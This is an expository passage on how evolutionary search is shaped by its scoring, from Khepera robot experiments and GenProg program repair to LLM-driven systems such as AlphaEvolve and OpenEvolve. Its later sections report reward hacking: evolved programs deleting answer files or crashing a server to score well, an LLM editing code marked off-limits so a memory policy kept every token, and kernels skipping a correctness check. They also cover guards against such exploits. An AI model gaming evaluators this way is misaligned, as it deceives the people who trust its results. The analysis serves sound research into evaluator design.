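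### When novelty is worth its cost

Gomes and colleagues found that novelty search reached solutions of similar quality to ordinary fitness even in tasks that weren't deceptive, so there may be little downside to trying it when the behaviour measure is sensible. More recent work mostly combines novelty with fitness. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes pure novelty search, which aims to collect new behaviours, from novelty-augmented optimisation, where novelty is an extra term that helps a search for a high score escape dead ends. The paper reports that its own method, which runs novelty search on several tasks together, copes with deceptive landscapes in the combined setting.

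Other methods, called *quality-diversity* algorithms, search for many different solutions, each good of its kind. A candidate competes mainly with others that behave similarly, so a robot halfway along a detour doesn't have to beat one in a dead end. Most of these algorithms sort candidates into a grid or archive whose limits the designer has to set. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) shows that an ordinary genetic algorithm can do the same if the program adjusts each candidate's fitness for local competition. It reports better results than existing methods, including in behaviour spaces with many dimensions, where designers have the most reason to worry about novelty.

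*Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) describes a program that learned its own rules for deciding which candidates survive. In one version, training rewarded only high fitness, not variety. The learned rules still kept varied populations and reached higher fitness than a standard genetic algorithm. On a simulated two-legged walker, they maintained about 40% of the variety of a leading quality-diversity algorithm, while the standard genetic algorithm kept less than 10%. Since training didn't reward variety directly, variety probably helped the populations reach high fitness.

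Variety doesn't always predict success, however. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studies searches in which a large language model, a program trained to generate text, writes new candidates in place of random mutation. Models that produced more novel solutions did not end up with better ones. A better predictor of success was how often a model improved on the best solution so far. The goal of these searches was still to raise fitness, and the researchers measured novelty but didn't use it to choose parents. The finding doesn't contradict the maze results, where novelty helped because the fitness function led the search into a dead end. When small improvements do lead towards the goal, a search that keeps finding them needs novelty less.

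## Robots scored on results alone

Novelty search avoids misleading guidance by leaving the goal out of the score. A designer can instead score only the result, leaving the search to find the method. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada moved partway towards this in two experiments on the same small robot. They specified the behaviour in detail in the first experiment, then dropped part of the specification in the second, and a more complicated behaviour evolved.

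### Driving round a corridor

In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) evolved neural networks to drive a Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. Its eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other, detect nearby objects. The whole search ran on the physical robot, which tested the networks one after another in a ring-shaped corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide. The goal was to explore as much as possible without hitting anything.

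The robot couldn't measure its own position, so the fitness function used only its wheels and sensors. The score at each step was

*V* × (1 − √Δ*v*) × (1 − *i*)

Here *V* is the average speed of the wheels, Δ*v* is the difference between their speeds (with backward rotation counted as negative), and *i* is the highest proximity sensor reading. All three range from 0 to 1.

Each factor rules out a different useless behaviour. Without *V*, a robot could get full marks by standing still. Without the second factor, it could spin on the spot, turning its wheels fast without touching anything. Without the third, it could push against a wall with its wheels still turning. The table gives idealised scores for these robots and for one that drives straight along the corridor at 60% of full speed.

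| Robot | *V* | 1 − √Δ*v* | 1 − *i* | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still, away from walls | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Spins on the spot, away from walls | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pushes against a wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Drives along the corridor | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

The last column shows why multiplying the factors matters. If the score were their average, each useless robot would score close to the good one. The square root also makes the penalty for turning steep, since a Δ*v* of only 0.04 lowers the score by 20%.

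The population had 80 networks, and each generation took about 39 minutes. At first the best robots crept straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second, while most of the others rotated on the spot. By around the 50th generation, the best ones drove smoothly round the corridor without bumping into the walls.

Some features of the solution came from the robot and the corridor, not from any term in the formula. The best robots never went faster than 48 millimetres per second, although their motors could reach 80. The network read its sensors only every 300 milliseconds, so at full speed the robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between readings and often hit a wall. The formula also treats both directions of travel alike, but in every run the robots ended up driving with the six-sensor side in front. Those that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners.

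None of the three factors measures exploration, though. In a narrow, ring-shaped corridor, a robot that drives fast and straight and stays off the walls will also go around the ring, so this behavior came partly from the corridor's shape.

### Returning to a charger

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada put the Khepera in a small walled arena in a dark room. A tower of lamps stood in one corner, above a patch of floor painted black to represent a battery charger. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and recharged instantly whenever the robot was on the black patch. The trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps, whichever came first. The real battery lasts about 40 minutes and takes another 30 to recharge, so the experiment would have taken about six years with it instead of ten days.

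The new fitness function was simpler. Each step earned *V*(1 − *i*), except that steps on the black patch earned nothing, and the program divided the total by 150. No term rewarded finding the charger. The function also no longer rewarded driving straight, and Floreano and Mondada pointed out that a robot could now do reasonably well by spinning far from the walls.

A population of 100 networks evolved for 240 generations. The best network of the last generation drove across the arena in long, nearly straight lines and turned sharply at the walls. It returned to the black patch when its battery had fallen to about a tenth of full charge, about five steps before it would have run out. Then it turned round and left at once.

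This beat spinning because of the battery. A robot that spins in the middle of the arena for 50 steps scores at most 50/150, or 0.33. One that recharges in time can live for 150 steps. If it spends 10 of them on the black patch and earns 0.6 on each of the others, it scores 84/150, or 0.56. With a fixed trial of 150 steps and no battery, the spinning robot could score up to 1 and would win. The battery therefore discouraged spinning, as the missing factor would have.

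Floreano and Mondada ran several tests to find out what the network had learned. In the clearest one, they started the robot from four places equally far from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the black patch, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight to it. Since the starting places were the same, the difference must have come from the battery reading.

They also switched off the lamps. The robot still crossed the arena and turned at the walls, but as its battery ran low it began to circle in the middle, probably searching for the light. So it seems to have used the light to find the charger, mostly when it needed to recharge.

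The evidence from inside the network is harder to interpret. One of its five hidden neurons became steadily more active as the robot headed home on a low battery. When Floreano and Mondada placed the robot at points all over the arena, the same neuron's activity varied with the robot's position and the direction it faced. They call this an internal map, but the activity of any neuron that receives light and proximity readings will vary with position to some extent, and they analyzed only one network. Cutting the feedback connections among the hidden neurons didn't show whether the network contained a map either, because the robot could then no longer navigate properly.

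From a few starting positions, the robot also missed the charger on its first attempt, mostly by a few millimetres, although it could reach the charger from the same places if it was already moving. Fitness was still rising when the run stopped. Another run with different initial weights reached a similar fitness in 150 generations.

### What the designers had already decided

Floreano and Mondada present the second fitness function as a general "survival criterion" that the surroundings turn into specific demands. This fairly describes how homing arose, but the function was not an aggregate fitness function, which would score only the completed task. The goal was for the robot to return to its charger, and the function scored speed and distance from walls, which are both behavioural terms.

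The designers now did much of the guiding through the arena instead of the formula. They chose a battery that ran down in 20 seconds, put a lamp above the charger and gave the robot sensors for light, floor colour and charge. They also withheld points on the black patch, so a robot could not raise its score by staying there. That rule may have been unnecessary, because the patch was so small and so close to the walls that a robot would have scored almost nothing there anyway.

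When the researchers added small obstacles to the arena from the start, the robots did not learn to return to the charger regularly. Adding the obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the charger helped a little, but after almost 1,000 hours the best robots could still reach it from only a very few starting positions. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that populations evolved for homing adapted very quickly to other important changes in their surroundings when evolution continued.

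Floreano and Mondada suggested going further by dropping the fitness function and letting the robots that live longest reproduce. With the same arena and 150-step limit, a robot that parked on the charger would get the highest possible score.

In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai describe a task that comes closer to scoring the result alone. A Khepera robot has to drive over a black area to switch on a lamp at the other end of the arena, then go to the lamp and stay under it. Its score is the share of the trial it spends under the lit lamp. A robot gets zero if it switches on the lamp but never reaches it, or if it waits under the lamp without having switched it on.

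### When every candidate scores zero

Scoring robots on results alone runs into the bootstrap problem, because a robot that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that never moves. If every candidate fails, fitness-proportionate selection would have to divide by a total fitness of zero, so the program has to choose parents at random.

The average wait for a first success grows quickly with the number of steps in the task. Suppose a task has three steps and a random controller has a 1 in 20 chance of completing each one. If the chances are independent, only 1 controller in 8,000 completes all three. A population of 100 then has about a 1.2% chance per generation of containing one, so the average wait is about 80 generations. At 45 minutes per generation, as early in the homing experiment, that is two and a half days of testing. The wait is likely to be longer if random selection fills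 the population with near-copies, because each generation then tests fewer different controllers.

Proportionate selection also causes a problem when the first candidate succeeds. If that candidate scores 0.01 and the rest score zero, it becomes the only parent of the next generation, however clumsy it is.

Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, measured the problem in a simulated task for six robots. The arena held 18 lit beacons, and each went out when enough robots were within 25 centimetres of it at the same time. The team's score was the share of beacons it put out. When two robots were enough, several runs stayed at zero for many generations, until random changes produced a team with some success, whose descendants improved rapidly. When a beacon needed three robots, most runs had the problem and only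 a minority found a good strategy.

In *Design of Autonomous Navigation Controllers for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004), Barlow notes two further faults in a score that counts only complete success. A candidate that almost succeeds scores no better than one that fails completely, and one that barely succeeds can't raise its score by improving.

### Starting with an easier task

One answer is *incremental evolution*, in which the search solves an easy version of the task first and then starts on a harder one with the resulting population. The designer can change either the fitness function or the surroundings between stages. Barlow describes an experiment by Nakamura, Ishiguro and Uchikawa that changed the surroundings and kept the fitness function the same. A robot had to pick up a peg and carry it out of an arena. It began the first stage with the peg already in its grip, the second in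 front of the peg with its arm lowered, and the third with its arm raised. This produced a successful controller, whereas evolution on the final version alone never achieved appreciable fitness.

Barlow applied the idea to unmanned aircraft that had to find a radar, fly to it and circle close around it. Each candidate was a small program that received the strength and approximate direction of the radar's signal and set how far the aircraft banked. Each simulated flight lasted four hours. The easiest radar stayed in one place and transmitted continuously. Harder ones transmitted intermittently or moved, and the aircraft received no signal while a radar was moving.

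Barlow used four separate measures instead of combining them into one score: the average distance to the radar, the distance at which the aircraft circled it, the time spent flying level, and the penalty for sharp turns. To decide whether a run had worked, he compared the evolved programs on these measures with a program that was only just good enough.

Some runs that started from random programs produced acceptable controllers even for difficult radars, but starting from populations that had already evolved on the easiest radar greatly increased the success rate. The last of these experiments, on a radar that moved and transmitted intermittently, produced controllers that could also handle all the other types. Barlow also put evolved controllers on a wheeled robot with microphones in place of the radar receiver, and the robot drove to a loudspeaker and circled it.

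Scoring controllers by their average distance to the radar lets selection compare even poor ones from the start. The sequence of radars then keeps each new task within reach of the current population. But the designer has to choose the sequence, and Barlow warns that the wrong steps can make evolution fail. A population that spends too long on an easy task may also lose the variety it needs for a hard one. A fair comparison has to include the evaluations that an incremental run uses on the easier tasks.

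### Selecting without adding up the scores

Barlow's four measures give each candidate several scores, which the program must use together to choose parents. The usual method is a weighted sum, but the designer then has to decide in advance how much each score counts relative to the others. *Pareto selection* uses no weights. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other dominates form the *Pareto front* and get the first rank. The program then sets them aside, gives the front of the remaining candidates the second rank, and so on.

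Suppose three aircraft are scored on two objectives, and lower is better for both.

| Aircraft | Average distance to the radar (nautical miles) | Sharp turns |
|---|---|---|
| A: flies to the radar and circles close to it | 6 | 10 |
| B: weaves its way to the radar and circles farther out | 12 | 30 |
| C: flies straight past and never turns | 118 | 0 |

A dominates B because it is better on both objectives. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since A is closer and C makes fewer turns. So A and C share the first rank, and B gets the second.

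With a weighted sum, the result depends on the weight. If each turn counts as much as one mile, the totals for A, B and C are 16, 42 and 118, and A comes first. If each turn counts as much as 12 miles, the totals are 126, 372 and 118, and C comes first. Pareto selection keeps A whatever a turn is worth. But it also ranks C above B, even though B does the job, if badly, and C doesn't do it at all.

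### Proxies as separate objectives

Trianni and López-Ibáñez tested this kind of selection on the beacon task, with the average share of beacons each robot visited as a second objective. This is a proxy, because a robot that stays at the first beacon it meets will seldom put any out, while one that moves around may meet other robots. But visiting more beacons doesn't help if the robot never waits long enough for the others to arrive. If the designer added the two scores together, a team that only toured the beacons could beat one that put out a few. With separate objectives, the touring team can't displace the team that puts out the most beacons.

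The second objective, a proxy, helped when each beacon needed three robots and the bootstrap problem was severe. Runs that used it produced good teams every time. It made no substantial difference to the number of beacons put out when two robots were enough and the bootstrap problem was mild.

Pareto selection avoids the problem seen with the bicycle, where a shaping reward that left the ranking of total scores unchanged could not guide a genetic algorithm. A separate objective changes which candidates become parents but leaves the goal score intact, so the designer can still use that score to pick the winner. Novelty can serve as the second objective because it too varies among candidates that all fail.

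Trianni and López-Ibáñez also returned to the corridor experiment, using a different, simulated robot in a looping maze with both left and right turns. They first used a single score much like the one from 1994. The robots drove fast and spun away from walls, always in the same direction. This earned high scores even though the robots got trapped in parts of the maze and visited less than 20% of it. The Khepera had driven complete laps with a similar formula, so the result depends on the robot, its network and the course.

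They then treated fast, straight driving and distance from obstacles as two objectives. Many of the robots that evolved followed the walls. They drove more slowly, to keep a constant distance from the wall, but explored the maze very well. Weighted sums of the same two objectives produced wall-following only occasionally, and the results were sensitive to the weights. With 20% of the weight on driving, the robots just stayed away from walls. With 60% or more, most drove fast and did not avoid obstacles.

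A third task, in which ten robots had to move as a group, had a similar problem. The robots started close together, so they could earn points for compactness by standing still. Some runs ended this way even when movement carried 80% of the weight. When compactness and movement were scored as separate objectives, every run produced at least one solution that was reasonably good at both.

### What Pareto selection does not prevent

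The maze runs also produced robots like aircraft C. Some drove fast without avoiding anything, and others stayed away from obstacles without going anywhere. Selection kept them because each was among the best on one objective. The same rule also keeps useful compromises, so someone has to separate those from the useless extremes afterwards.

An exploit can survive in the same way. If a fault in the simulator gives a candidate an impossibly good score on one objective, no valid candidate can dominate it. If one trick raises the scores on every objective, the candidate that uses it will dominate the valid ones, just as it would win if there were only a single score.

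Adding more objectives also weakens selection. The chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is one in two with two unrelated objectives, but only one in eight with four. More candidates then share the first rank, and the program needs another rule to choose among them. Trianni and López-Ibáñez used the size of the region of possible scores that the solutions dominate.

They found that a single score works better when the designer already has a good one, because the search doesn't spend effort on other compromises. In the maze, the single score was slightly better at producing robots that combined speed with distance from obstacles. It did worse only on how much of the maze each robot visited, which neither objective measured. They could track this because they worked in simulation. Floreano and Mondada needed an external laser and a special helmet to track the Khepera's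 position, and they used these only to study robots that had already evolved.

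## Evolved programs scored by tests

Floreano and Mondada's robots could raise their scores only by moving around the arena. An evolved computer program may also be able to raise its score by interfering with the evaluator, the code that computes the score, because the two usually run on the same machine. The score usually comes from tests, which cover only some of the inputs the program will have to handle, so passing them is a proxy for being correct.

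### Repairing programs with GenProg

GenProg, which Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced in 2009, evolves repairs for faulty C programs. Each candidate is a patch, a list of changes to the program. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of one from elsewhere in the program, or replaces a statement with such a copy. The developer supplies tests, at least one of which fails because of the fault. A patch's score is the number of tests the patched program passes, and the search stops when a patch passes them all.

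One of the programs was supposed to sort lists of numbers but sometimes got the order wrong. According to the collection of anecdotes edited by Lehman and colleagues, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg found a patch that made the program always return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. A better test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

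In another case from the collection, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave it and all the others perfect scores. The evaluator has to keep its answers where programs cannot reach them, because stricter tests of the output would not have prevented this.

### Patches that pass and patches that work

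These anecdotes don't show how often such patches occur, but Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) counted them in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They call a patch *plausible* if the patched program gives the correct output on every test, and *correct* if it removes the fault.

Qi and colleagues examined the published patches from GenProg and two related systems. RSRepair makes similar edits but searches at random, and AE works through single edits systematically. They ran the patched programs on the original tests, compared the outputs with the right answers, and analysed every plausible patch. For each incorrect patch, they found or wrote a test that exposed its fault. They also built a deliberately crude system called Kali, which can only remove functionality by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always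 false, or making a function return early.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults considered | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Faults reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 | – |
| Faults with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Faults with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the reported repairs had not passed the tests properly. Some test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only whether it finished with an exit code of 0, which usually means that a program ended without an error. A program that stops immediately with that code passes such a test without doing anything.

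Fixing the scripts would have removed these patches, but most of the remaining ones were also wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion. (There are more patches than faults because GenProg often produced several for the same fault.) Some of the 104 deleted useful features, and others created security holes by removing checks. A deletion can easily pass the tests if they barely cover the deleted code.

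Deletions are also much easier to find. In a file of 1,000 statements, there are 1,000 ways to delete one statement but about a million ways to copy one statement to another place. If each mutation is equally likely to be a deletion, an insertion or a replacement, any particular deletion occurs about once in 3,000 mutations and any particular insertion about once in three million.

An earlier study reported that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising if most of the patches simply remove code. Ease of maintenance was another proxy, and the study did not indicate that any of the developers noticed the patches were wrong.

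### Better tests, but no better patches

Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added the tests that exposed the bad patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch. The new runs produced no patches, so the better tests removed the exploits but did not help the search find correct repairs.

One possible reason is that GenProg could not produce the right repairs. A later system called SPR could build correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults. GenProg could build only three of those patches, so no fitness function could have selected the others.

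The other possible reason is the bootstrap problem. Most of the faults made only one test fail. If a program passes 19 of its 20 tests, a correct patch raises the score to 20, but a nearly correct patch leaves it at 19. Selection can remove patches that break other tests, but it can't favor the remaining patches that are closer to a repair. This would also explain why RSRepair, which doesn't use evolution, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

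The GenProg team does not seem to have disputed the counts in print. Martin Rinard, one of Qi's co-authors, later complained in a letter to Communications of the ACM that the team had known about the errors since autumn 2014 and still had not corrected its websites. He also noted that 36 of the 105 faults were deliberate changes to the programs' behavior, leaving 69 real faults.

Their later work acknowledges the general problem. Le Goues co-wrote a 2015 study of repair systems that overfit their tests. In the talk *Automatic Patch Generation*, Le Goues (2016) called patch quality the field's key challenge, because most techniques rely on test cases. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say that GenProg mattered mainly as an "existence proof" that a program could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. Two correct patches are enough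 to support that claim, but not the original figure of 55.

Researchers have since tried to make the tests harder to exploit. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) lists several tools that generate new test inputs to expose bad patches, and describes newer attempts to predict from the code whether a patch is correct. According to Rinard's letter, Prophet, a system that learned from human patches, correctly repaired 18 of the 69 real faults and produced patches for another 21 that passed the tests but were wrong. A developer would have had to reject more than half of its apparent repairs.

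### A language model in place of random mutation

GenProg can only rearrange code that is already in the program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a large language model write the changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tested it on 67 mathematical problems and describe how it works:

1. The user supplies a simple starting program, a description of the problem and an evaluator.
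2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs in its population and includes them in a prompt, along with any advice from the user.
3. The language model writes a modified version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and gives it a score.
5. The higher-scoring programs become the basis for further changes.

A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a language model can rewrite a whole section so that the parts still fit together. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines with thousands of samples.

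In most of the mathematical experiments, the evolved program was a search method. Suppose the task is to find a network with as many connections as possible that contains no triangles. Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve evolve a program that searches for such a network rather than one that constructs it directly. The evaluator gives this program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores the best network it finds. One slow, compute-intensive call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each need little compute.

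AlphaEvolve has several open-source counterparts, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. OpenEvolve divides its population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. In all these systems the evaluator is the fitness function, and the user usually has to write it.

### Choosing the verifier

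Georgiev and colleagues found that their results depended strongly on the choice of verifier, the part of the evaluator that checks and scores a solution. Some verifiers drew the search towards stable but trivial solutions.

They also found that a continuous score sometimes worked better than a count. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for moving two cylinders closer together, much as GenProg's tests gave no credit for a nearly correct patch. A score based on the distances between the cylinders made searches faster and more successful.

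AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes instead of solutions, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models in the set-up. Others arose because the verifier checked only a finite number of points for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere.

For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

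*f*(*x*) = −sin²(10π*x*)

is zero at all these points, so it passes, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. Checking every 0.05 would catch this function but not −sin²(20π*x*). A safer check also limits how steep the function may be. If its slope never exceeds 2 in either direction, it can fall by at most 0.1 between a checked point and the midpoint of the gap. The verifier can then require a value of at least 0.1 at each checked point. This rejects some valid functions, such as one that is zero everywhere, but never accepts an invalid one.

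Georgiev and colleagues recommend carefully designed and robust evaluators. They do not report how many of their runs found loopholes, and they do not compare ways of preventing them.

### What eleven mathematicians ran into

A later paper, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), examines how people outside the development team coped with these problems. For the study, 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed them and analysed their messages and experiment records.

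Exploits are reportedly a frequent failure. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. When an evaluator measures such a list, the candidate's code determines the length it receives, even if the user has protected the evaluator's code from changes. The evaluator could prevent this by copying the result into an ordinary list before measuring it.

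AlphaEvolve's interface included a critique agent, a language model that checked each new experiment for known weaknesses before the search began. Bäuerle and colleagues found it useful, but exploits remained common. They don't report how many experiments had exploits or compare experiments with and without the agent, so its benefit is an impression from interviews. They also have a reason to favor AlphaEvolve, because they work at Google DeepMind, which built it, but this makes their account of its failures more credible.

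The mathematicians got better results by starting with short runs, looking at what evolved, correcting the evaluator and starting again. One wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible, but scoring only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance. A member of the development team suggested giving partial credit, with a high penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges was a very different problem from cutting them all.

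If the penalty is too small, an incomplete solution can score better than a complete one. Suppose the score to minimise is the number of planes plus a penalty multiplied by the fraction of edges missed. A ten-dimensional cube has 5,120 edges. If five planes miss one edge, the penalty has to exceed 5,120 before six planes that cut every edge get a better score. A user can avoid this calculation by using partial credit to guide the search and accepting only complete solutions at the end. Some participants did something similar by asking for the best score with no violations.

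### A memory policy that kept everything

When a language model reads a long text, it stores a set of numbers for each *token*, a word or part of a word, and uses them as it writes its answer. This store, called the KV cache, can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' numbers to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve such policies. The goal was for the model to answer well with only a small part of the cache, and the score was the model's accuracy on a benchmark that mainly tests finding information in long texts.

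In one set of experiments, Poudel and colleagues ran four searches of 500 iterations each. In the final test, each policy was supposed to discard 88% of the cache, leaving about 490 of 4,096 tokens. Policies from two of the searches scored 95.6, while the model with its full cache scored 95.7. The researchers found this suspicious, inspected the two policies, and found that both kept every token.

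The original code ranked the tokens, moved the best ones to the end of the list and returned only those. A mutation had removed the instruction that dropped the rest, so the policy returned every token. The evaluator measured accuracy but didn't check how many tokens the policy kept.

When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing instruction and retested the same two policies, their scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. ChunkKV, a hand-designed policy, scored 69.2, and the best policy from the wider project scored 84.6. The exploit may also have harmed the policies directly. When a policy keeps every token, its ranking doesn't affect accuracy, so selection can no longer improve the ranking or stop mutations from damaging it.

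Testing on more data did not reveal the problem. The policies were scored on small parts of the benchmark as they evolved, while the 95.6 came from the full version. A policy that keeps everything will do well on any set of questions unless the evaluator checks the limit.

The new evaluator requires each policy of this kind to return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates. It treats any other output as invalid, regardless of accuracy.

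The same exploit appeared in another search of 1,500 iterations. After 1,073 iterations, the best policy scored 90.7 and seemed to be a real improvement. By iteration 1,264, the best policy was one that kept everything, with a score of 95.6. This time the language model had changed a part of the program that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce these marks, and its standard prompt did not mention them.

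Poudel and colleagues recommend explaining the restriction in the prompt and rejecting any change outside the permitted area. They also suggest using a more capable language model, which they expect to stay within such limits more often. They measured how the two policies scored once kept within the limit, but did not test these recommendations.

### Kernels that skipped the check

A similar problem embarrassed the Japanese company Sakana AI in February 2025, after it announced the AI CUDA Engineer. This system used language models and evolution to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana AI claimed that these kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

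People outside Sakana AI tested the kernels and found that some of the reported gains were not real. The company then published a correction, explaining that the system had exploited a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It said it had made the evaluator more robust and would revise its paper.

Speed is an especially risky score for a program because the fastest program is one that does none of the work. Only the correctness check stops such a program from getting the best score, so any gap in the check can allow an enormous speed-up from skipping work.

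### Classifiers that were partly lucky

An evolved program can also score too high without exploiting anything. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini language model and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs and scored them by their errors on a set of validation examples. Kramár and colleagues kept separate test examples out of the search.

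The best evolved design had a test error of 2.53%, down from 3.53% for the starting design, which closed about half of the gap to the best possible performance. But the improvement on the test examples was smaller than the validation scores had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute much of an early jump in those scores to luck, because training the same design from different random starting values gives different results.

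The more designs a search tests, the more luck is likely to inflate the best score. If 2,500 equally good designs received scores with random errors, the best would on average look about 3.5 standard deviations better than it really was. Training each design nine times and averaging the results would reduce these errors to a third. Kramár and colleagues trained each design several times to reduce the noise, but they don't report how much this narrowed the gap between validation and test results.

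Held-out examples, like repeated trials of a robot, can expose a candidate that scored well by luck, but they seldom reveal a fault in the evaluator. In a separate AlphaEvolve search for test prompts, some candidates scored well by crashing the server meant to respond, because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures. They recommend starting with a small search, comparing its scores with measures the search does not optimise, and fixing any discrepancies before running a larger one.

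### Proof instead of tests

For some mathematical problems, a proof can replace the tests. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small *Kakeya sets*, sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In their version, the coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime, and the arithmetic wraps around at *p*. They wanted a rule that would work for infinitely many primes, but the evaluator could test it on only a limited number of them. The score was the average size of the sets, adjusted for *p*.

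In three dimensions, one of the evolved rules gives a set of

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived formulas like this one along with proofs, and Georgiev and colleagues compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, they went further and had a third system, AlphaProof, translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean accepts only complete proofs, so a rule that happened to work for the tested primes could not have passed.

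This worked only because the proof was fairly simple and the Lean library already contained the mathematics it needed. In four dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and Georgiev and colleagues had to check them by hand. A person also has to check that the Lean statement matches the original question, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would still pass. For most software, nobody has written down exactly what the program should do, so there is no complete statement to prove.

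### A second model as a guard

Another defence is to have a language model read each new program and check whether it solves the problem. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) built this check into Vesper, a system they describe in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. A coding agent (a language model that can read files and run programs) writes each candidate. If a second model flags a possible exploit, Vesper bars the candidate from becoming a parent.

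Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on a standard problem, which is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's result was 2.6358. The researchers ran each version of Vesper twice with the same budget. In some versions, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts.

| Model that wrote the programs | Database of earlier attempts | Share flagged as exploits | Best valid result with the guard | Best valid result without it |
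|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the guard improved the results with the larger model, but their figures show a tie in one comparison and a worse result in the other. With the smaller model, the guard made both results worse. The guard uses part of the budget, and with the larger model it reduced the number of candidates by about a quarter.

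The guard did keep exploits from topping the rankings. Without it, the highest raw scores from the larger model were above ten billion. Those searches still found good packings, perhaps because Vesper chose 30% of its parents from programs outside the top fifth. Ishibashi and colleagues then discarded every score above 3.

A little geometry shows that this is safe. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. By a standard inequality, the square of the sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. The sum of the radii is therefore at most

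√(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Any higher score must be false, and the evaluator can reject it without using a language model. To catch smaller errors, the evaluator can take each circle's position and radius from the candidate, check that none of the 325 pairs overlap and that every circle lies inside the square, and add up the radii itself. An exact check like this takes little compute for circles, so a second model is more useful for problems where nobody can write an exact check.

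Ishibashi and colleagues did not have people check the guard's decisions, so they don't know how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. The smaller model served as the guard in every version, so it may miss more exploits when a more capable model writes the programs.

They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. This would count against the advice from Poudel and colleagues to use a stronger model, but the conclusion rests on only two models and two runs per version. A model's access to files may matter as much as its ability. When Ishibashi and colleagues used GPT-5.2-codex in OpenEvolve, which only requests code from the model and gives it no access to files, the highest raw score among about 1,500 candidates was 2.54. In Vesper, the same model could read and run everything in its working folder, including the scoring code.

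## What selecting on a proxy does to the goal

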